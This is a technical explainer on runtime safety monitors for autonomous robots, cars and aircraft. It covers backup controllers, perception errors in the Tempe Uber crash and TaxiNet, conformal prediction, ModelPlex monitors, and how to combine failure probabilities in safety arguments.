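An overcautious monitor makes the machine less useful, and people may switch it off. Using several backup controllers can reduce interventions, because a command is safe if at least one of them could recover from it. Jäger and colleagues did this for a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its planned path along a pavement. One of its two backup controllers drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more situations, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and usually recovered sooner. Before operation, they computed each controller's safe set for different curves in the path. During operation, the monitor considered only the curves just ahead, which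 gave a larger safe set than covering every possible curve would have.

In 1,000 simulated runs with a steering fault, the robot with both backup controllers was 44 centimetres off its path on average when the monitor intervened, compared with 41 and 39 centimetres when it had only one of them, so the main controller had slightly more freedom. The robot never went more than 97 centimetres off the path. The monitor looked only one control step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead.

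The same monitor failed badly on the real robot. With a one-step prediction, the robot strayded 5 to 11 metres from its path, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. In a more realistic simulator, predicting ten steps ahead appeared to be enough. On the real robot, ten steps were enough for each backup controller alone, but with both together the robot broke the one-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Only a 15-step prediction kept it within the limit in every test. A longer prediction also makes the monitor intervene earlier.

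The second backup controller therefore added little freedom compared with the margin the real robot needed. Jäger and colleagues then tried the system with a neural network as the main controller, using a 12-step prediction. The robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path on three runs over an urban course. That is encouraging, but three runs provide little evidence about rare failures.

A monitor can also be too narrow, because a car that avoids every collision may still skip a required stop or enter a closed area. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, added such mission rules to a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would make the mission impossible. In 108 simulated drives with faulty high-level commands, 73% of missions succeeded with this monitor, compared with 44% with an ordinary Simplex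 monitor, which checked only driving safety and detected none of the mission faults.

In drives without faults, the new monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. When it looked only one or two steps ahead, it detected problems too late, so it intervened three times as often in the faulty drives as when it looked four steps ahead, and far fewer missions succeeded.

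Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 missions that failed despite the new monitor. The fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane, had activated in all 30. In 24 of them, the car still violated a driving-safety limit, such as the minimum distance to other vehicles. They conclude that the fallback needs to improve more than fault detection does. Slowing down in a lane is a reasonable response to many problems, but nobody had proved that it would keep the car safe in dense traffic, so the induction argument behind Simplex didn't apply.

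## Monitoring what the learned perception reports

A runtime assurance proof assumes that the measured state is right, and in many machines that measurement comes from a neural network. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 33 metres to stop. Its camera network reports that the wall is 50 metres away when the true distance is 30. The monitor compares 50 with 33 and approves the next command. If the network keeps overestimating the distance by 20 metres, the monitor orders full braking when the wall is 13 metres away, and the car hits it at more than 15 m/s. This can happen even if the rule, the code and the backup controller are all correct.

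Nobody can state the largest error that a camera network might make on any image it receives, so the monitor cannot allow for noise in the reported distance by subtracting that maximum. The network may also fail to report an object, or the software may get the distance right but misjudge where the object is going.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber's self-driving division was testing hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors worked, and radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

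| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
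| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated a walking woman as a newly detected object with no known movement. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved about six metres between when the software first detected her and when it detected the emergency.

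The car had enough room to stop for much of that time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 m/s. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. Even with those limits and a one-second delay, the car could have stopped in about 62 metres.

Uber designed in that delay because it was concerned about false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. In Tempe, the car covered nearly 19 metres during that second. By then the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in such cases the system would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

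The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, since she had looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. The simulated system began braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software detected the emergency. Much of the benefit therefore came from braking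 immediately, which gave the woman time to walk clear.

A monitor that applied a safe-distance rule to the predicted paths would not have detected a problem until 1.5 seconds before the impact, because none of those paths crossed the car's before then. More driving on the same route would not necessarily have exposed the fault, since Uber's cars had already driven it about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changes, and made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's system was driving.

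### Independent sensors and consistency checks

Engineers have several ways to check perception without knowing the right answer.

| Check | What an alarm establishes | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor | Two sensors disagree, so at least one is wrong | Conditions that affect both sensors |
| Physical or temporal consistency | The reports cannot all be true | An error that stays the same over time |
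| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | The image is unlike the training images | A familiar kind of image that the network handles badly |
| Monitor of internal activations | The network's internal values resemble those that came with past errors | Errors with ordinary internal values |

A second sensor helps most when it fails in different conditions from the first. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, together they miss one in a million. Now suppose it rains heavily 1% of the time and each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians in heavy rain and 0.05% otherwise. Each still misses about one in 1,000 overall, but together they miss about one in 40,000, even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather. So an assessor should ask how often the sensors fail together.

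The second sensor's data must also reach the monitor without passing through the software that the monitor checks. Uber's car had lidar, radar and cameras, but the same software combined and classified their data. A monitor that used only the measured positions could have calculated that something was crossing the road, however the software classified it. But raw sensor data also contain reflections and harmless objects, so such a simple monitor may brake too often.

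Consistency checks compare successive reports with the laws of motion. If a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s, the distance should shrink by 2 metres every tenth of a second. If the network reports 50 metres and then 43 a tenth of a second later, at least one of them is wrong. But the network in the first example, which always reports 20 metres too much, would report 50, 48 and 46 metres and pass. An error proportional to the distance is easier to catch. If the network reports 10% too much, the reported distance shrinks by 2.2 metres every tenth of a second, which doesn't match the speedometer.

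In Tempe, the car's perception system changed its classification of the same object more than five times in 4.4 seconds. A check on the labels could have flagged them as unreliable, and the car could have slowed down as a precaution. The alarm alone would not have shown that a collision was coming.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

Networks tend to work well on images like those in their training data and less well on others, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, includes new kinds of object, corrupted images and deliberate attacks in this category. The true answers are often unavailable during operation, so engineers monitor changes in the inputs and outputs instead of measuring accuracy.

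A typical detector gives each image a score for how unusual it is, for example its distance from the training images in the network's internal representation. The engineer chooses a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. If the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, a camera taking ten images a second will produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. The machine can wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but this delays its response, and false alarms often come in groups because successive images are so similar.

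A network may interpret an unusual image correctly, so a more direct way to detect errors is to look for patterns in the network's internal values, or activations, that tend to accompany them. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tested this on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway.

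TaxiNet takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to it. On 11,108 test images, its average error was about 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading. The position error is large compared with Boeing's main requirement to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

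The run-time check consists of rules about the activations in TaxiNet's last layers. If an image matches a rule associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, the system rejects it and takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row, it aborts, for example by handing control to the pilot. The check accepted 9,125 of the test images (82%).

| True heading | Test images | Correct without the check | Correct among accepted images |
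|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 96% | 96% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 67% | 73% |
| Right | 1,972 | 52% | 63% |

The published counts also show that the check rejected 34% of the images whose heading TaxiNet had misclassified and 11% of those whose heading it had classified correctly. The check is a useful filter, but two-thirds of the heading errors still reached the controller.

### From image errors to leaving the taxiway

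Whether an error is dangerous depends on what the aircraft does next. To analyse the closed loop, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network's 24 layers with a table, based on the test images, that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position and heading. They combined the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, then used a program called PRISM to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centreline) or turn more than 35 degrees from the centreline.

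The risk of an error within the first two steering decisions can be calculated by hand from the published figures. If the aircraft starts on the centreline and heading straight, TaxiNet's estimates make the controller go straight 61% of the time, turn right 27% and turn left 12%. After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the centreline and heading right. The next estimates then have a 3.7% chance of making the controller turn right again, mostly because TaxiNet estimates that the aircraft is on the centreline and heading left. In the model, a second right turn exceeds the heading limit. The risk from two left turns is negligible, so the probability of an error within two decisions is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. This probability falls to about 0.4% if the controller receives only images that pass the run-time check.

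PRISM calculated such probabilities for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. The model's size depends on how many positions and headings it distinguishes, so a network with a billion parameters would be no harder to analyse. But the probabilities in the table are estimates from a limited number of images. When Păsăreanu and colleagues included this uncertainty, the calculation got no further than four steps in two hours.

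The model also treats successive images as independent, so if the check rejects 18% of images, the chance of three rejections in a row is only 0.6%. On a real taxiway, each image is almost the same as the last, so the system would probably abort more often than the model predicts.

In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu acknowledges that the test images may not be representative but says that the system should be safe at least in the average case. That is a sensible minimum, but a system that is safe on average can still be dangerous in some conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They then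 made a separate probability table for each lighting condition and calculated the risk over two periods of 20 steps.

| Lighting in the two periods | Highest probability of straying too far from the centreline |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Both conditions pooled | 30.7% |

These figures assume at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. An engineer who saw only the pooled result would underestimate the risk at night and greatly overestimate it by day. A detector of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a network can perform badly in the dark even if its training data contain plenty of dark images.

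Watson and colleagues also give a rule for lighting that changes in an unknown order. The engineer has to find a condition on the aircraft's likely positions that, if it holds before any period, still holds after it. If the risk in each period is then at most ε, the risk over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. A risk of at most 3% per period gives a risk of at most about 26% over ten periods.

Random image noise can also cause failures. *SAVER* (2024) tested an aircraft using TaxiNet that started 5 metres from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees off course, and taxied for 100 metres. With noise added to every pixel, its chance of getting within 1 metre of the centreline was below 90%.

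### Assuming that the network can be wrong in any way

The probability tables do not protect against errors that never occurred in the test images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes the network can give any estimate at any time. The researchers first confirmed that the controller is safe when every estimate is correct. A program then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe, and turned the result into a monitor.

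The monitor reads only TaxiNet's estimates, but it avoids the weakness of the monitor of the car approaching the wall because it also relies on the aircraft's known starting position and a model of how the aircraft moves. The estimates determine the steering commands, which determine where the aircraft goes, so the monitor can work out which estimates would cause an unsafe command, even if all of them are wrong. The guarantee does not hold if the starting position is wrong or the aircraft doesn't move as modelled, for instance because of a crosswind or a slippery surface.

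The smallest version of the monitor has seven states. The version for 303 possible network outputs has 301 states, and the program took 82 seconds to generate it.

The same analysis yields requirements for the network that are less strict than perfect accuracy. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline and heading further right. TaxiNet may report that the aircraft is heading right from the middle of the taxiway, or heading straight ahead on the right-hand side, because the controller turns left in both cases. Engineers can use these requirements to train and test the network, which partly makes up for its lack of a specification.

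The monitor prevents the aircraft from leaving the taxiway, but it stops the aircraft too often for an airport to rely on it. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability that TaxiNet would trigger the monitor and found that it approached 100% as the journey got longer. The probability rose more slowly with a more accurate version of the network.

### Proofs with an artificial camera

Another option is to keep the perception network in the proof and replace only the camera with a second network that generates an image for each position. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett built such image generators for the taxiing task and for a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). Their generators vary the images using physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can see which conditions a proof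 covers. Earlier generators used random numbers that had no physical meaning.

For the braking car, they divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an earlier generator of black-and-white images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. With their own generator of colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498, leaving 1,825 undecided after 550 hours.

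This is a big improvement in what verifiers can handle, although the images were only 32 pixels square. The failures are also useful because developers can try to reproduce them on a real car. But as with the generated images in VNN-COMP, the proofs don't cover images from a real camera, and Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators only on simulated images.

### Conformal prediction

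Conformal prediction, which Kapoor and colleagues used to set thresholds for their formulas, can put a statistical limit on a network's errors without a model of the network. Suppose engineers collect 999 images with known distances and record how much the network overestimates each distance. For a 5% error allowance, the threshold is the 950th smallest error, because (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950.

If the next image comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are ranked. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, and so of not exceeding the threshold. If the threshold is 4 metres and the network reports 50 metres, the monitor should use 46 metres in its calculations.

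The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With any one set of 999 images, the true error rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The 95% is also an average over conditions, so a network that stays within the threshold in 99% of bright images and 59% of dark ones reaches 95% overall if nine images in ten are bright.

An error allowance of 5% is far too high for most safety functions. For an allowance of one in a million, the threshold's rank among the n calibration errors is (n + 1) × 0.999999. This rank can't be greater than n, so the engineers need at least 999,999 calibration images. With that number, the threshold is the largest error in the set, and there is still a 37% chance that the true error rate is above one in a million. To be 95% confident that it isn't, they need about three million images, the same number that the zero-failure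 bound requires.

They also cannot take all these images from a few long drives, because the proof requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new images must be equally likely. Driving data violate this condition because successive images show nearly the same scene, fog affects a whole drive at once, and a network calibrated in summer may have to work in snow. The machine's own actions also affect which images it records next. If TaxiNet steers the aircraft off the centreline, the camera will take images from positions that were rare in the calibration data.

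Engineers can reduce the problem of similar images by using only the largest error from each drive, much as Kapoor and colleagues did with their recordings. Guaranteeing a failure rate of one in a million drives then requires data from about a million drives.

Some versions of conformal prediction allow for distribution shift, but each needs additional information. If engineers can assume that the probability of any event differs by at most 3 percentage points between calibration and operation, they can keep the 5% allowance by calibrating for 2%. With 999 scores, this moves the threshold from the 950th smallest score to the 980th. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* applies a similar idea to predictive monitors. But if the possible shift is as large as the allowance, no finite threshold is enough. An allowance of one in a million would require a shift smaller than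 one in a million, which nobody could demonstrate for a change of season.

If engineers know how much more common fog will be in operation, they can give the foggy calibration images more weight. This doesn't help if the calibration set has no foggy images. Adaptive methods raise the threshold after each error and lower it when there are no errors, which keeps the long-run error rate close to the target even when conditions change. However, they need the true answer soon after each prediction, and errors may still cluster in the first minutes of fog, when they are most dangerous.

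### Monitors that are themselves learned

Some monitors learn from recorded or simulated runs to predict danger. For example, an aircraft approaching a runway may have only uncertain camera readings of the vehicles crossing it. The monitor has to estimate the probability of a collision from the readings so far. A regression model can learn to make this estimate without a model of how the vehicles move.

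In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn a hidden Markov model, which gives the probabilities of moving from one true state to another and of each sensor reading in each state. Because the data are limited, they learn a range for each probability instead of a single number. The monitor then calculates the highest risk that any combination of values within these ranges allows.

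Suppose the method starts with a range of 1% to 99% for the chance that a waiting vehicle moves onto the runway, and gives this range the weight of ten observations. The vehicle then moves in nine of 90 observations. The lower limit becomes (10 × 0.01 + 9)/100, or 9.1%, and the upper limit (10 × 0.99 + 9)/100, or 18.9%. The ranges for rarely visited states stay wide, so a lack of data leads to a high estimated risk. An ordinary Markov model has a single number for such a state, which may be very inaccurate and make the state look safe.

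The new monitor comes with several proofs, but they don't cover everything that a user would want to know.

| Claim | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same readings | Proved | The model has the right states, and every true probability is within its range |
| The ranges converge on the true probabilities | Proved | The model has the right states, and the amount of data grows without limit |
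| The calculation time grows only polynomially with the length of the trace | Proved | None beyond the model itself |
| After a particular training run, the ranges contain the true probabilities | Not proved | |
| The monitor raises few false alarms and misses few dangers | Estimated | Tests on up to 500 simulated traces per problem |

The fourth row matters most to an assessor because the first guarantee depends on it. In the runway example, if the true probability were 8%, there would still be a nearly 30% chance that the vehicle would move nine or more times in 90 observations. In that case, the calculated range would start above 8% and exclude the true value. Even an ideal monitor can be wrong in a particular case, because it has only the same uncertain readings.

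In the tests, the new monitor's risk estimates were usually cautious. On a problem with two robots that must avoid each other, an ordinary Markov model underestimated the risk in almost half of the traces, while the new monitor almost always overestimated it. The new monitor's estimates were also closer to the ideal monitor's than those of a regression model or an existing monitor based on conformal prediction. The comparison with that existing monitor isn't entirely fair, because it was designed for systems whose motion involves no randomness.

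Results were weaker when the proofs' conditions were not met or the problem was large. When Skurka and colleagues left some variables out of the model of a simple board game, the new monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. On a runway problem with 10,760 states, every learned monitor gave results far from the ideal ones, and training for a version with twice as many states didn't finish within 12 hours.

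Speed may also limit where engineers can use the method. On the larger robot problem, the new monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for regression. That is fast enough for an aircraft on approach but ten times too slow for the racing drone's 500 commands a second. The training data came from simulations that record the true state at every step, so even fully converged ranges would describe the simulator's vehicles and sensors. Engineers would still have to show that real vehicles and sensors behave the same way.

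## Combining proofs, monitors and test results in one safety argument

A proof about a car's controller is about a model of the car. It applies to the real car only if the brakes, tyres and sensors behave as the model assumes. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which is a proved property of a model and the data behind it, from an operational guarantee, which is a property of the real machine in its actual surroundings. Engineers can derive the operational guarantee from the abstract one if every assumption holds.

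The proof of the RSS following distance assumes that the car can brake at a minimum rate. If ice prevents the car from braking that hard, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the car. A safety argument therefore has to support the assumptions as well as the proof.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more subject labels, 637 in all. Of these labels, 53.8% concerned modelling, such as how the model simplifies the machine and how accurate it is. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception.

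Papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks. The few they stated mostly concerned training, or how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes. Assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees, even though missing an obstacle can clearly cause a safety guarantee to fail.

These shares are rough because the broadest modelling label may include some assumptions about sensors and networks, and authors may omit assumptions to save space. Li and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but suspect that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. Even if a proof states no assumption about perception, an assessor should consider whether it depends on one.

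Some assumptions are precise enough for a program to check. One paper in the survey assumes that at most a fixed number of measurements are missing from any window of a given length. A monitor can count the missing measurements and raise an alarm when there are too many. This method can't check the assumption that the camera network detects every pedestrian, because the monitor would need the pedestrians' actual locations.

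Many safety guarantees hold only for certain starting states. In the cruise-control proof, for example, each car's starting speed could vary by only 0.2 metres per second. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers report the size of the set of starting states and test how the result changes as the set grows.

### Checking that the machine still fits the model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a monitor from a proved model. The monitor checks whether the real machine still moves as the model predicts. The main example is a water tank that must never overflow. Suppose the tank holds up to 100 litres and the controller adjusts the flow at least once every ten seconds. When the tank contains x litres, the controller may choose any inflow up to (100 − x)/10 litres per second. Even if it then waits the full ten seconds, the level can't exceed 100 litres, so by induction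 the tank never overflows.

A real valve may let in more water than the controller commands. A monitor that only watched for an overflow would raise the alarm too late. The ModelPlex monitor instead compares each reading with the previous one and checks that:

1. the chosen flow was within the permitted range for the earlier level;
2. the new level equals the earlier level plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time;
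3. no more than ten seconds have passed, and neither level is negative.

Suppose the tank contains 95 litres and the controller chooses 0.4 litres per second, which is below the limit of 0.5. Five seconds later the model predicts 97 litres, but the sensor reads 98. The tank hasn't overflowed and the controller chose a permitted flow, but the second check fails, so the proof no longer applies. At 98 litres the controller may choose up to 0.2 litres per second. If the valve keeps adding an extra 0.2, the tank will be full in five seconds. The controller is allowed to wait ten, so the tank could overflow before the controller changes the flow.

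To derive these checks, a theorem prover tries to show in advance that the model can lead from one reading to the next. This doesn't hold for every pair of readings, so the prover is left with unproved conditions, which become the monitor. The machine only has to insert its measurements into them and do the arithmetic. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts at a safe level and every pair of readings passes, the level was safe at every reading.

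The comparison detects a deviation only after it has begun, which may be too late. A second monitor therefore checks each command in advance, using a limit on how far the real machine can deviate from the model. If the true inflow can exceed the command by up to 0.2 litres per second, the controller may command at most 0.3 litres per second when the level is 95 litres. The monitor would reject 0.4, and a verified backup action would take over, as in the Simplex architecture. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible without such a limit. Their method replaces the assumption that the model is exact with the assumption that its error stays within a limit, which engineers can support much more easily with measurements.

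A real monitor also has to allow for sensor noise, or it would raise an alarm at every small difference. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) deals with machines whose sensors reveal only part of their state. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program in *VeriPhy* and tested the result on robot hardware. The proofs leave open whether the physical model is accurate, which their monitors check during operation.

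Engineers can use the same approach for driving, and *Slow Down, Move Over* combines ModelPlex with its verified model of RSS. But the method needs equations for how the state changes. A monitor can detect that a car is braking less than the model predicts, but not that a camera network has missed a pedestrian, because the pedestrian isn't in the measured state.

### Why engineers can't multiply two failure rates

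Suppose a car's main controller issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and tests show that the monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. Multiplying these figures gives a valid estimate of one undetected failure in ten million hours only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the main controller does.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, according to the summary in Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict, so the experiment rejected independence with 99% confidence.

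Some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. In the earlier example, heavy rain made the camera and radar more likely to fail together. Two networks trained on similar images will probably do poorly on many of the same scenes.

Testing is a poor way to rule out such joint failures. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail jointly once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate of three in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

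Using several versions can still make a system more reliable. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) notes that Knight and Leveson found considerable benefits on average. It is hard to work out how much a particular system has gained. The question matters again because extra versions now take little effort to write with language models, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports. Versions written by the same model could easily share mistakes.

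### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities for two systems without assuming that the systems fail independently. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The other is a much simpler hard-wired system that might have no design faults.

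For a system this simple, an assessor can estimate the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. This is different from its failure rate, which measures how often it fails. Applied to a car with a main controller and a simple monitor, the argument goes as follows:

1. An undetected failure occurs only if the main controller fails and the monitor misses it.
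2. A perfect monitor never misses a failure, so the monitor must be imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.
3. The monitor has a flaw or it doesn't, whatever the current situation. If the main controller's failure rate is known, learning that the monitor has a flaw doesn't change the chance that the controller fails in the next hour. Engineers can therefore multiply the two probabilities.

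If the main controller fails at most once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the rate of undetected failures is at most

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The zero-failure bound requires 30,000 hours of failure-free testing to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour at 95% confidence, or 300 hours for each of 100 cars. Supporting 10⁻⁷ per hour by testing alone would take 30 million hours. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood apply the argument to computers that must meet deadlines and consider a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour achievable.

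Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" for combining figures that are themselves uncertain. If an assessor is 95% confident in the main controller's figure and 90% confident in the monitor's, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident in the product of the two figures.

The product is also an average over two very different possibilities. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 3,000 hours a year. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, they would have 0.3 undetected failures a year on average. But every car runs the same monitor, so there is a 99.9% chance that the fleet never has an undetected failure and a 0.1% chance that it has up to 300 a year. If several undetected failures occur, the assessor should conclude that the monitor is flawed.

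### Conditions for using the bound

The bound depends on an accurate failure rate for the main controller on the roads where the car will drive. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, stresses that test results carry over only if the test cases are statistically representative of operation. Retraining the main network also means repeating the 30,000 hours, although the monitor's figure still applies if the monitor's rule, sensors and computer stay the same.

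The main controller and the monitor may share parts, such as sensors, and a failure there can disable both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term M for the rate of such failures:

undetected failures per hour ≤ M + (failure rate of the main controller) × (probability that the monitor is imperfect).

For learned perception, M can easily dominate. Suppose the monitor gets its distances from the same camera network as the main controller, and the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. M is then 10⁻⁴, a thousand times larger than the product, and the monitor hardly helps with these errors.

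Even with separate sensors, an assessor may have doubts that affect both figures. If the main controller fails in testing because the team misunderstood a requirement, the team may have made the same mistake in the monitor. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a single allowance for shared causes. In their example of a two-channel shutdown system, the allowance is 10⁻⁵ per demand (an occasion on which the system must act). The main channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and the simple channel has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The total is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of which comes from the allowance.

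Besides detecting a failure, a monitor must raise the alarm early enough for the system to respond, and the response must be safe. The bound doesn't cover unsafe fallbacks like the one that made the Cruise taxi pull over with a pedestrian underneath.

### Where the one in a thousand comes from

Littlewood and Rushby would base their estimate of the probability that the monitor is imperfect on its simplicity, a precise specification, a computer-checked proof and failure-free tests. They consider values from one in 100 to one in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. Any failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and developers must then replace the monitor and restart the assessment.

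A proof doesn't reduce the probability to zero. Burns and Littlewood list four ways in which a "perfect" timing analysis can still be wrong:

- The model of the hardware is inaccurate.
- The theory has a flaw.
- The analysis tool has a bug.
- An engineer uses the tool incorrectly.

In 1994 researchers published a proof about message delays on the CAN bus, the network that connects many of a car's computers. Carmakers used the analysis to check systems in at least 20 million cars before other researchers found a flaw in 2007. The flaw could make the calculated delays too short, although Burns and Littlewood say one could deduce that no deadlines would be missed.

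Another source of evidence is the record of earlier systems, which *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses. That record alone won't support a probability of imperfection as low as one in 1,000. By the zero-failure bound, a developer would need 3,000 earlier monitors, made in the same way, that all turned out to be perfect. Nobody can observe perfection directly either, because a system can run for years without its faults causing a failure. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

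The figure is therefore largely expert judgement, as is part of the 10⁻⁷. Burns and Littlewood accept this, but argue that experts would otherwise have to guess the whole system's failure rate, whereas the bound lets others see and dispute each part of the estimate. The bound is deliberately pessimistic about imperfect monitors, since a monitor with one obscure flaw would still catch most failures. It isn't pessimistic about M or the probability of imperfection, so an assessor should spend most of their effort on those two figures.

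### Correct monitors with the wrong rule

A monitor can be proved to match its specification even if the specification is wrong. For example, a monitor verified against the drafted robot-arm rule that lacked a deadline would never raise an alarm. Littlewood and Rushby therefore define perfection as never missing a critical failure, whatever the written specification says. A serious mistake in the specification makes the monitor imperfect, so the assessor has to include the chance of such a mistake in the one-in-1,000 figure.

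Choosing what to monitor is also difficult. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty. The computer managing the fuel gave the correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms.

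They recommend taking the monitored rule from the safety argument for the whole aircraft rather than from the requirements for one component. In this case, the monitor could have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. It would have raised the alarm much earlier, probably without many false alarms.

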